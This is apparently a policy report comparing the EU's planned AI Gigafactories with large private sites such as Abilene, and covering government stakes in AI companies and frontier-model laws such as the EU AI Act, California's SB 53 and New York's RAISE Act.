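In February 2025, the European Commission announced the AI Gigafactories, which would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. It called them "akin to a CERN for AI", referring to the European particle physics laboratory. At the start of that month, the largest AI site that Epoch AI tracked had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, so the target was a reasonable definition of frontier scale at the time.

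Abilene was running about 100,000 chips by December 2025, before the EU had issued its formal call for bids. That one American site was already well ahead of the size that a Gigafactory would have years later, because its chips were newer. The EU counts its minimum in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Crusoe has disclosed that each Abilene building holds 50,000 Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and each of these chips does the work of about two and a half H100s.

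EuroHPC finally opened bidding for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) provides for four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases. By November 2026, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had reached the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

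| Site | H100-equivalents | Share of Abilene in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 2% |
| Medium Gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 2% |
| Large Gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 4% |
| Medium Gigafactory, complete | 75,000 | 7% |
| Large Gigafactory, complete | 100,000 | 10% |
| All seven Gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | 22% |
| Abilene, December 2025 | 255,000 | 25% |
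| All seven Gigafactories, complete | 600,000 | 59% |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 100% |

The Gigafactory figures are minimums, and a consortium can build more without getting more EU money. The EU expects a complete large site to have 150 megawatts for its computers. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, that would be enough for about 185,000 H100-equivalents, or more with newer chips. The Abilene figure is partly an estimate, because Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the last two of the site's eight buildings would be running by November. Oracle said in September that it had delivered the other six.

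Even so, the gap will probably widen. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will have 18 months from signing to start operating. By then Microsoft should have finished a Wisconsin site with about 2,260 megawatts for its computers, the biggest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is fifteen times the power the EU expects a large Gigafactory to have when complete. The second phase of each Gigafactory also depends on an EU budget that doesn't exist yet.

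### What Europe's public money buys

In the first phase, the EU will contribute €100 million to each medium site and €200 million to each large one, and national governments must at least match this. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), the EU's share totals €1 billion, which is all it has committed so far. The EU could add up to €4 billion in the second phase. Private investors are supposed to supply at least €20 billion of the €30 billion total.

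By the end of July, 18 of the EU's 27 member states had promised a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a Politico report. The Dutch government declined because it had no room in its budget and didn't want to commit money years in advance.

The winning consortia will pay to build and run the sites. In return for public money, the EU and the member states will get computing time over five years at an agreed price. If that price were €2 per hour for one H100-equivalent, the €400 million of public money for the first phase of a large site would buy 200 million hours. That is enough to run about 4,600 of the 40,000 H100-equivalents continuously for five years. Other customers would use nearly 90 percent of the capacity. The public share would be smaller if the price also covered the software and support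 that EuroHPC wants.

A Gigafactory will therefore be mostly a private data centre with governments as its first large customer. This limits what taxpayers can lose, because the EU can contribute no more than 17 percent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to get the full €1 billion. The consortium will also earn most of its revenue outside the public contract, so if commercial pressure leads it to change its plans, the reasons will mostly lie outside that contract too.

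### The price of matching a frontier campus

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of computing power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. A government would need a similar sum to match it, even if it could build as quickly and cheaply as Crusoe and buy chips on Oracle's terms. The same sum would fund CERN, whose budget is about $1.5 billion a year, for about two decades.

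If computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the initial cost and lasts four years, replacing it would cost another $5.5 billion to $6.2 billion a year. The EU's maximum contribution to all seven Gigafactories, over their whole life, would cover roughly one year of replacements. Electricity for a site drawing a gigawatt would add about $500 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and considerably more in much of Europe.

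The United States could afford this, since $31 billion is less than half a percent of annual federal spending. For the EU it would be about a seventh of a year's budget, and most countries couldn't afford it alone. Building one such campus also wouldn't match a developer's total capacity, since OpenAI, for example, uses several sites. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, a copy of Microsoft's finished Wisconsin site would cost about $86 billion.

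### What smaller public machines are good for

Much useful work needs far less computing, and the work most relevant to safety is independent testing of AI models. When Britain announced its research machines in 2023, it promised its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) priority access to them. Isambard-AI's chips have about 520 terabytes of fast memory in total. If one running copy of a frontier model took up 4 terabytes, the machine could hold about 130 copies, which is plenty for many tests. Safety researchers can also train small models with deliberate flaws to check whether their tests find those flaws.

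Testers are more likely to lack access to the models than to lack computing power. A developer won't hand over its weights unless it trusts the security of the machine, and a university supercomputer with hundreds of outside users is a poor place to keep them. A public machine is therefore best suited to models whose weights anyone can download. To test a closed model, testers would need a specially secured public site or permission to work on the developer's own systems.

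Public machines can also support research that companies have little reason to fund. Some of this research, such as building a language model for an Indian language with few speakers, has no obvious customer. Other work could embarrass the companies that sell AI, and researchers who depend on computing credits donated by those companies may hesitate to do it.

A government that runs its own machine also learns what running one costs. Officials who have paid for staff screening, restricted networks and shielded rooms will find it easier to judge whether a company is exaggerating the cost of safety conditions. The government also has to employ people who understand chips and models, some of whom could later work for a regulator. The Gigafactory tender may help in a smaller way, because bidders must give a price per hour for each type of chip, but a price offered to win a public contract doesn't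 reveal the company's costs.

A public machine can also serve as a backup supplier. Suppose a tax office relies on a commercial model, and the government wants to suspend the developer for breaking a safety rule. The threat is more credible if a public machine can run an open model for the office's most urgent work. The backup would probably be less capable. It would also displace other users, so the government would need to decide in advance who gets priority. The EU hasn't secured a firm right to such priority. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model, a Gigafactory only has to make its best efforts to give public users the capacity in one block.

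Building public capacity places no obligations on private developers. A government can set safety conditions for anyone who uses its machines, and Davies and Vipra recommend exploring conditions on access. But a developer with a million H100-equivalents at one campus has no reason to accept conditions in exchange for a share of a public machine with 40,000. The conditions would apply mainly to start-ups and universities, which don't train the most capable models. A successful start-up would soon outgrow the public machine, and the conditions would then stop applying unless its contract also covered later models.

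The conditions on the Gigafactories are mostly meant to protect European control and security. A public governance body will have to approve changes of ownership, and access for foreign customers that could threaten European security. The consortium must screen users across the whole site, including those who rent capacity through an American cloud company. The US government has no comparable rights at Abilene. The minimum requirements for a Gigafactory cover European control, energy and computing capacity. For model safety, EuroHPC relies on the EU's AI Act, which applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer trained them.

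### Delay, old chips and powerful customers

Public procurement is slow. The EU took over 17 months to go from announcing the Gigafactories to asking for bids, while Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Bids were first due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU then moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites is now 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. If the winners sign in early 2027 and use their full 18 months, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028, slightly later than the mid-2028 date in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

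Permitting adds to the delays caused by public funding. In Poland, which wants one of the medium sites, a data centre takes about 49 months from start to finish, including 25 months waiting for official decisions and appeals, according to the Polish data-centre association figures reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*. The association wants faster permits and may have chosen figures that support its case. But if they are roughly right, a Polish consortium could meet the 18-month limit only on a site that already had most of its permits.

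Chips become outdated while officials deliberate. Buying computing time instead of machines passes some of this risk to the consortium, but fixing the price creates another risk. If the market price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the public buyers would be paying about four times the market rate by the start of the fifth year. If a shortage pushed prices up, they would pay less than the market rate. The EU has some protection, because the price for a given amount of computing in the second phase can't exceed the price in the original bid. Choosing suppliers on price alone is also risky. India's AI Mission gave work first to the lowest bidders, and critics complained that this encouraged companies to offer old chips near the end of their lives.

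Public ownership also does little to reduce dependence on American chipmakers. El Derecho reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware. EuroHPC wants each Gigafactory to have European-controlled software within four years of opening, but it only encourages European chips. Washington could refuse to license the next generation of chips, as it can in the Gulf. China has gone furthest in using public money to reduce this dependence. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. This supports domestic chipmakers, but it leaves the data centres with weaker hardware than American developers have.

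Finally, powerful companies may take most of the benefit. Sitaraman and Parek note that critics have accused NAIRR of strengthening the big cloud companies, whose tools researchers learn on donated credits. In Europe, KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium that a foreign hyperscaler dominates. The association's members would compete with those companies for capacity, but its concern is reasonable. EuroHPC adopted part of the idea by requiring European owners to control the company that leads each consortium. American cloud companies can still take part and rent large blocks of capacity, and the services they sell from those blocks are exempt from the rules on European control. EuroHPC accepts this because the sites need paying customers from the first day. Governments could reduce the risk by buying a larger share of the capacity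 themselves, but they would have to spend more.

### A state programme at the frontier

Some proposals go much further and would have governments develop frontier models themselves. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. European proposals are usually modelled on CERN, with several countries sharing the cost and the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that such an institution would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is about the price of the Abilene data centre, so the institution would have to be selective about its projects.

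Supporters argue that a public laboratory would have no investors pressing it to release a model early. It could spend more on safety, share its methods, and give government evaluators complete access. It could also delay a dangerous model without going bankrupt. But public ownership doesn't guarantee caution, because governments have their own reasons to hurry, especially if they see AI as a military technology.

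The effect on competition depends on whether the public programme adds to the private developers or replaces them. If it adds to them, it will compete for the same chips and researchers, and private developers might cut corners to stay ahead of it. A government that merged its country's frontier developers into a single project would end the race among them and have fewer copies of the most dangerous model weights to guard, but it might intensify the race with other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals could see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage.

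A single project would also concentrate power. A government that already commands the police and the army would also control the most capable AI, with no independent developer at the same level. Officials could use it to monitor opponents or replace staff who might refuse an illegal order. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would be harmful, mainly for this reason, and finds its effects on the race with China and on security less clear.

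Private development also concentrates power, in a few unelected executives, and supporters of a state project can fairly say that voters can at least remove a government. But a government that runs its own frontier laboratory has to regulate itself. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and judged their safety until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. A state AI project would need a similar separation from the start, with evaluators who didn't answer to the officials running it.

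Sharing control among countries would make it harder for any one leader to misuse the models. It would also slow decisions, and the country hosting the data centre could still take it over in a crisis. CERN avoids most of these problems because it has no commercial rivals and can safely publish its findings, but a frontier AI laboratory would have rivals and might have to keep some results secret.

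A more modest institute could study frontier models and safety methods without trying to build the most capable model. It would add little to the AI race and leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. The first phase of one large Gigafactory would provide enough computing for much of this research, if governments bought the whole site rather than a tenth of it.

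## Government shareholdings in AI companies

A government that wants a say in a frontier AI developer can own part of an existing company instead of running its own laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump all raised the idea of public stakes in AI companies, but they had very different amounts of control in mind.

### What a share gives its owner

The owner of an ordinary share receives part of any dividend the company pays, and makes a gain or loss on selling the share. Shareholders can usually vote on who sits on the board and on major decisions such as a merger. The information they get from a listed company is mostly the accounts it publishes for everyone. An investor who wants a board seat, private reports or a veto normally has to negotiate for them.

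Companies can separate the right to income from the right to a say in decisions. Buyers of Meta's new non-voting shares, for example, get income but no vote. In 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it control over some business decisions but no direct financial stake, according to *Year America Went Kinda Socialist*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

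The US government's stake in Intel gives it income but no control. In August 2025 it took about 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using federal support it had already awarded but not yet paid. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says* puts the holding at 433.3 million shares, which works out to about $20.50 each. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, Intel described the holding in its filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The stake therefore gives the government less formal influence than it had under the CHIPS grant terms.

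The stake has done well as an investment so far. It peaked at $61 billion and was worth roughly $41 billion after a sell-off, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

The US government appears to have used considerable power it already had over Intel to obtain its shares in the company. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers from an unsealed shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief was also told that "rejection will have consequences". The papers give only Intel's side, and the full meeting notes remain sealed.

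### The proposals for AI companies

| Proposal | Size of stake | Control | Basis for the account | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not specified | Not specified | OpenAI's own report, April 2026 | A proposal only |
| Shares from each leading developer | 5 percent | None reported | Two unnamed people | No announced agreement |
| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | 50 percent | Votes and half the board seats | A Senate bill, June 2026 | Not passed |
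| Federal stake in Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | Trump's remarks and unnamed officials | Reportedly not yet raised with Nvidia |

OpenAI's proposed fund would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI, including people who own no shares. The proposal, quoted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), leaves policymakers and companies to work out how to finance the fund and doesn't commit OpenAI to contributing any of its own shares.

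OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that leading American developers each put 5 percent of their equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026). Alaska's fund began with oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Financial Times reported the proposal on 2 July, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. It was unclear whether other companies would agree. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks and has instead explored a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector.

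When TIME asked Trump about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising the leading AI laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

The government would need to acquire a stake in Nvidia differently from how it acquired its stake in Intel. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has received no comparable grants that the government could convert into shares.

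Sanders's bill would go much further, imposing a one-time tax, payable in stock, equal to half the equity of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission, which the president would nominate and the Senate confirm, would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The public would also get equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says that the bill has virtually no chance of passing and that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10 percent.

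### What the stakes would be worth

In November 2026, unnamed sources put OpenAI's value at $1.25 trillion in a new funding round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A 5% stake at that valuation would be worth $62.5 billion. Prospective investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion for Anthropic, which would make a 5% stake worth $60–65 billion.

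These sums are large for a government but would be small once divided among households. A fund that held 5 percent of both companies and paid out a twentieth of its value each year would distribute about $6 billion, or roughly $18 for each of 340 million Americans.

Sanders expects his fund to hold about $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The $7 trillion would be half of the companies' equity, so together they would have to be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about $2.5 trillion of that, so most of the fund's value would have to come from larger businesses, presumably including hyperscalers that earn much of their money outside AI.

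The payments could also reduce the fund's control. OpenAI and Anthropic lose money, so they are unlikely to pay large dividends soon. If none of the companies paid dividends and the fund sold 5 percent of its shares each year to raise cash for the payments, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years. Sanders says taxpayers would lose nothing if the AI boom collapsed. They would not have paid for the shares, but the yearly payments would shrink, and households might have come to rely on them.

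### When the regulator is also an owner

A shareholder usually gains when a company releases products quickly and sells them widely, but a regulator sometimes has to stop the company from doing so. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The government had also ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national-security risks, and lifted those restrictions on 30 June.

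Officials managed both without owning shares in either company. If the government had held 5 percent of Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, and the order had lowered that value by 2 percent, its own order would have cost it about $1 billion on paper.

The financial interest that comes with a shareholding might not matter much by itself, because the Treasury already has a bigger interest in developers' profits, which it taxes at 21 percent once there are any. But that tax applies to every developer, whereas a stake in only one gives the government a reason to favour that company over its rivals. A share price is also a very public measure of success, and Trump regularly boasts about Intel's. If the fund paid dividends to citizens, voters would also have a reason to object to a delayed release. Many would notice a dividend of $1,000 a year, though few would notice one of $18.

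Safety policy can affect the value of these companies before it becomes law. Anthropic's prospective valuation fell from $1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion during the autumn, which would have cost a 5 percent owner $10–15 billion. Investors had become worried about spending on AI infrastructure and about new obstacles to data centres after the midterms, though nobody can say how much each worry contributed.

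A government shareholding in Nvidia would create the most direct conflict of interest. The Commerce Department decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China, so it would have a financial reason to approve more sales. The department also oversees NIST's work on AI security and has arranged most of the administration's share deals. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

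The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises governments to keep their roles as policymaker, regulator and owner separate. Moving the shares out of the Commerce Department would help, but the president would still appoint both the officials who manage the shares and those who regulate the companies. Diversifying the investments would help more. Alaska's fund invests broadly, so it doesn't depend on the price of oil companies' shares. An AI fund could likewise sell its shares in developers gradually and buy a wide range of assets, so that officials would have less to lose from regulating developers strictly.

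### Cato's count and the argument over it

The Cato Institute lists 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has acquired or sought a stake. Of these deals, 15 have closed in full, four have closed in part and 22 have only been announced. Other counts differ because they use different criteria. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion by July. It includes investments by the government's development bank, which Cato leaves out because Congress authorised them separately.

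Cato's main objection to government shareholdings is that they encourage favouritism. If the Pentagon owns part of one supplier and a competitor offers a better price, officials have a reason to choose the worse offer. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, gives examples. Three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket-motor business, the company won two large missile contracts. When Apple's chief executive sought a tariff exemption in August 2025, the administration reportedly pressed him to have Apple's chips made in Intel's factories. The L3Harris case is weak evidence, because a Pentagon that needed more missiles had good reason both to invest and to award the contracts. The Apple case is more worrying if the reports are right, because officials would have used tariffs to find customers for a company the government partly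 owned.

Lincicome also argues that taxpayers' gains are an illusion, because the government is unlikely to sell its shares and private investors would flee if it did. This seems too strong, since the Treasury sold its Citigroup shares over several months in 2010 and made a profit. He is more convincing when he points out that, excluding Intel, the portfolio had returned little by August and several other holdings had lost value.

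The legal basis for the US government's shareholdings is also thin. The Commerce Department has used the CHIPS Act to justify many deals, but the act gives the department no express authority to take shares. American governments have owned parts of companies before, but with the involvement of Congress. In the mid-1930s, a federal corporation set up by Congress held stakes in about half the nation's banks, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Congress also approved the bank rescues of 2008.

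Supporters reply that stakes can secure supplies of essential goods such as chips and metals, a benefit that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also recognises. They add that if the public helps to create very valuable companies, it should get more than promises in return. The supply argument fits Intel and the mining companies, which needed capital, but it fits OpenAI less well because private investors are still willing to put billions into the company.

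OpenAI may be offering to give away $62.5 billion because it sincerely wants to share the gains from AI. It may also hope to avoid a harsher tax, or to gain the federal government's protection by making it a part-owner. Intel's board papers mentioned the "benefits of having a friend in this administration". A government with shares in a struggling developer would also have one more reason to rescue it.

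### Which rights would improve safety

| Arrangement | Precedent | Income for the public | What it could add to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | Intel, 2025 | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Fund paying citizens a dividend | Alaska Permanent Fund | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Veto share | U.S. Steel, 2025 | No | Power to stop listed decisions |
| Inspection rights | Security agreements with foreign buyers of US companies | No | Knowledge of security and testing |
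| Shares voted by independent trustees | AIG, 2009 | Yes | Votes that regulators don't control |

A 5 percent holding with ordinary votes would hardly be better than a passive one, because other shareholders could easily outvote the government. It would count for even less at OpenAI, where the non-profit foundation appoints the directors under the structure adopted in October 2025.

A veto share could do more. It might let the government block the release of a model that had failed an agreed test, the transfer of model weights abroad, or the sale of the company to a foreign buyer. The U.S. Steel case shows that such a share works, since the administration used it in 2025 to stop the company from ending production at an Illinois plant. That veto protected jobs at an ageing plant, but a president could just as easily block an AI model because he disliked its answers about politics. The agreement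 would therefore have to list the grounds for a veto as well as the decisions it covers. Even then, the government could only use the veto to block decisions, not to make a developer spend more on security.

Officials also can't use a veto well if they don't know what the company is doing. Inspection rights would solve that problem, and the government can get them without owning shares. When a foreign company buys a sensitive American business, officials often require a security agreement and visit the premises to check compliance. Combining inspections with tradable shares would cause trouble, because inspectors would learn of dangerous test results before other investors did. Trump raised a similar concern about Nvidia in November, when he said a stake might expose the government to charges of insider trading.

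An independent trustee could keep some of these roles apart. After the government rescued the insurer AIG, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed a controlling stake in a trust in 2009, and three trustees voted the shares on the Treasury's behalf. Anthropic has a similar private trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold special shares that let them elect directors. That trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so independent trustees do not guarantee that a company will keep its safety promises. Sanders's commission would have a harder task than either trust, because it would be responsible both for restraining the companies and for a fund whose payments depended on their value.

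Companies may also resist giving up control more than giving up income. In July 2026 the Commerce Department sought 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, according to a Reuters report described in Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. The company offered 9.9 percent, the same as the government's stake in Intel, and refused to go higher. OpenAI has also reportedly offered a small holding, with no mention of a veto or inspections. To get those rights, the government will probably have to offer something in return.

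## Regulating models and their effects after the infrastructure is built

Under output regulation, companies build data centres where they like and as fast as they can, and their legal duties start with the models they train there. A legislature can require developers by law to test their models, without owning shares in the companies or offering them anything in return.

Those duties can begin at three points. Before release, a developer might have to test a model, publish the results or wait for permission. While customers are using the model, the developer might have to report accidents or withdraw it. After somebody suffers harm, a court can make the developer pay damages. All three points come after construction, but only the last requires harm to have occurred. Lawyers call rules that act before an event *ex ante* and rules that act after it *ex post*, so the label depends on the event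 chosen. A duty to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon is ex post relative to the data centre's construction but ex ante relative to an attack.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the European market, wherever the company trained it. These companies must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure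 against hackers. A law about models can therefore require security measures inside a data centre even if the building permit set no conditions.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

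The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice under which developers report a model's risks by the time of release, but Meta refused to sign. Officials may find a problem only after millions of people have started using the model. If the developer has published the weights, a recall can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

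### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, defined as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it gives the state no power to test a model or stop a release.

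SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, so a company that writes a weak one and follows it complies with the law. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own published rules, which nobody could do under the 2023 White House commitments. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

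New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the heavier duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
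| Main duties | Evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Much the same as California |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | AI Office, with access to the model | Attorney general, mostly from documents | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
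| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires an official to approve a model before release, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill would.

### Will Congress override the states?

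Congress can preempt state laws, or override them with a federal one, but it hasn't done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override state laws that conflicted with it.

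The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has a strong case about the president, since an order to federal officials can't repeal a state statute. But a state may still change its law under pressure. Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its AI law and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

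The White House wrote to the Utah senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent but died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one, so the bill doesn't seem to have hurt him with his party's voters.

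A preemption bill must specify whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which states can't exceed, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. In June 2026 a House draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

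On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the provision into a floor, though she hasn't published the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as a setback for the technology industry. A floor may be hard to apply. If a federal law required yearly audits, and incident reports within 15 days, while a state law required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, somebody would have to decide which law was "more protective".

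Matt Schruers, who leads the industry group CCIA, argues that a company working in 50 states needs consistent definitions, and that conflicting ones hurt small businesses most. That concern hardly applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose heavier duties fall only on a handful of very large developers. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is tax revenue it expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a debate on 1 December Fiefia said he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposed a freeze on state regulation, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

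The bill will lapse with the current Congress, so its sponsors must start again in January with a Democratic House and a president who has opposed most regulation. More state laws look likelier than a federal one in the near term. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts six states where Democrats won full control in November.

### Fines and the gain from early release

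Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion. The largest fine the Commission could impose is 3 percent of that, or $1.5 billion. Now suppose that skipping some risk assessments lets the developer release a model three months early, and that the model raises sales by 10 percent. The early release adds $1.25 billion in revenue. If half of that is profit, the developer gains $625 million.

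As with the penalties in a site agreement, the fine deters the company only if it thinks the chance of paying the full amount is high enough, in this case above about 42 percent. Releasing three months ahead of a rival may also win customers who stay. If the early release added 1 percent to the value of a company worth $1 trillion, the gain would be $10 billion, more than six times the maximum fine.

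State penalties are tiny by comparison. This company takes in about $5.7 million an hour, enough to cover California's maximum penalty for one violation in roughly eleven minutes and New York's higher maximum in about half an hour. A state could allege many violations at once, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the penalties alone won't deter a large developer.

The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat than a fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of the company's turnover, halting all its European sales would cost it over $800 million a month, and a two-month halt would cost more than the largest fine. But many customers would move to the company's older models, which would reduce the loss.

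### When lawsuits work and when they don't

A government can let injured people sue instead of setting rules in advance. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest way to do so. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them. It works worse when a company couldn't pay for all the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Lawsuits are also often cheaper to administer, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while regulators have to check every company.

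| Shavell's consideration | Ordinary AI harm, such as bad advice that injures a user | Catastrophic AI harm, such as an engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer about its model; the government about attackers and weapons |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | No |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Less likely, if chat records survive | More likely, because the model's role may be impossible to prove |
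| What does administration cost? | Lawsuits cost less than checking every use | Regulation is fairly cheap, because few developers are at the frontier |

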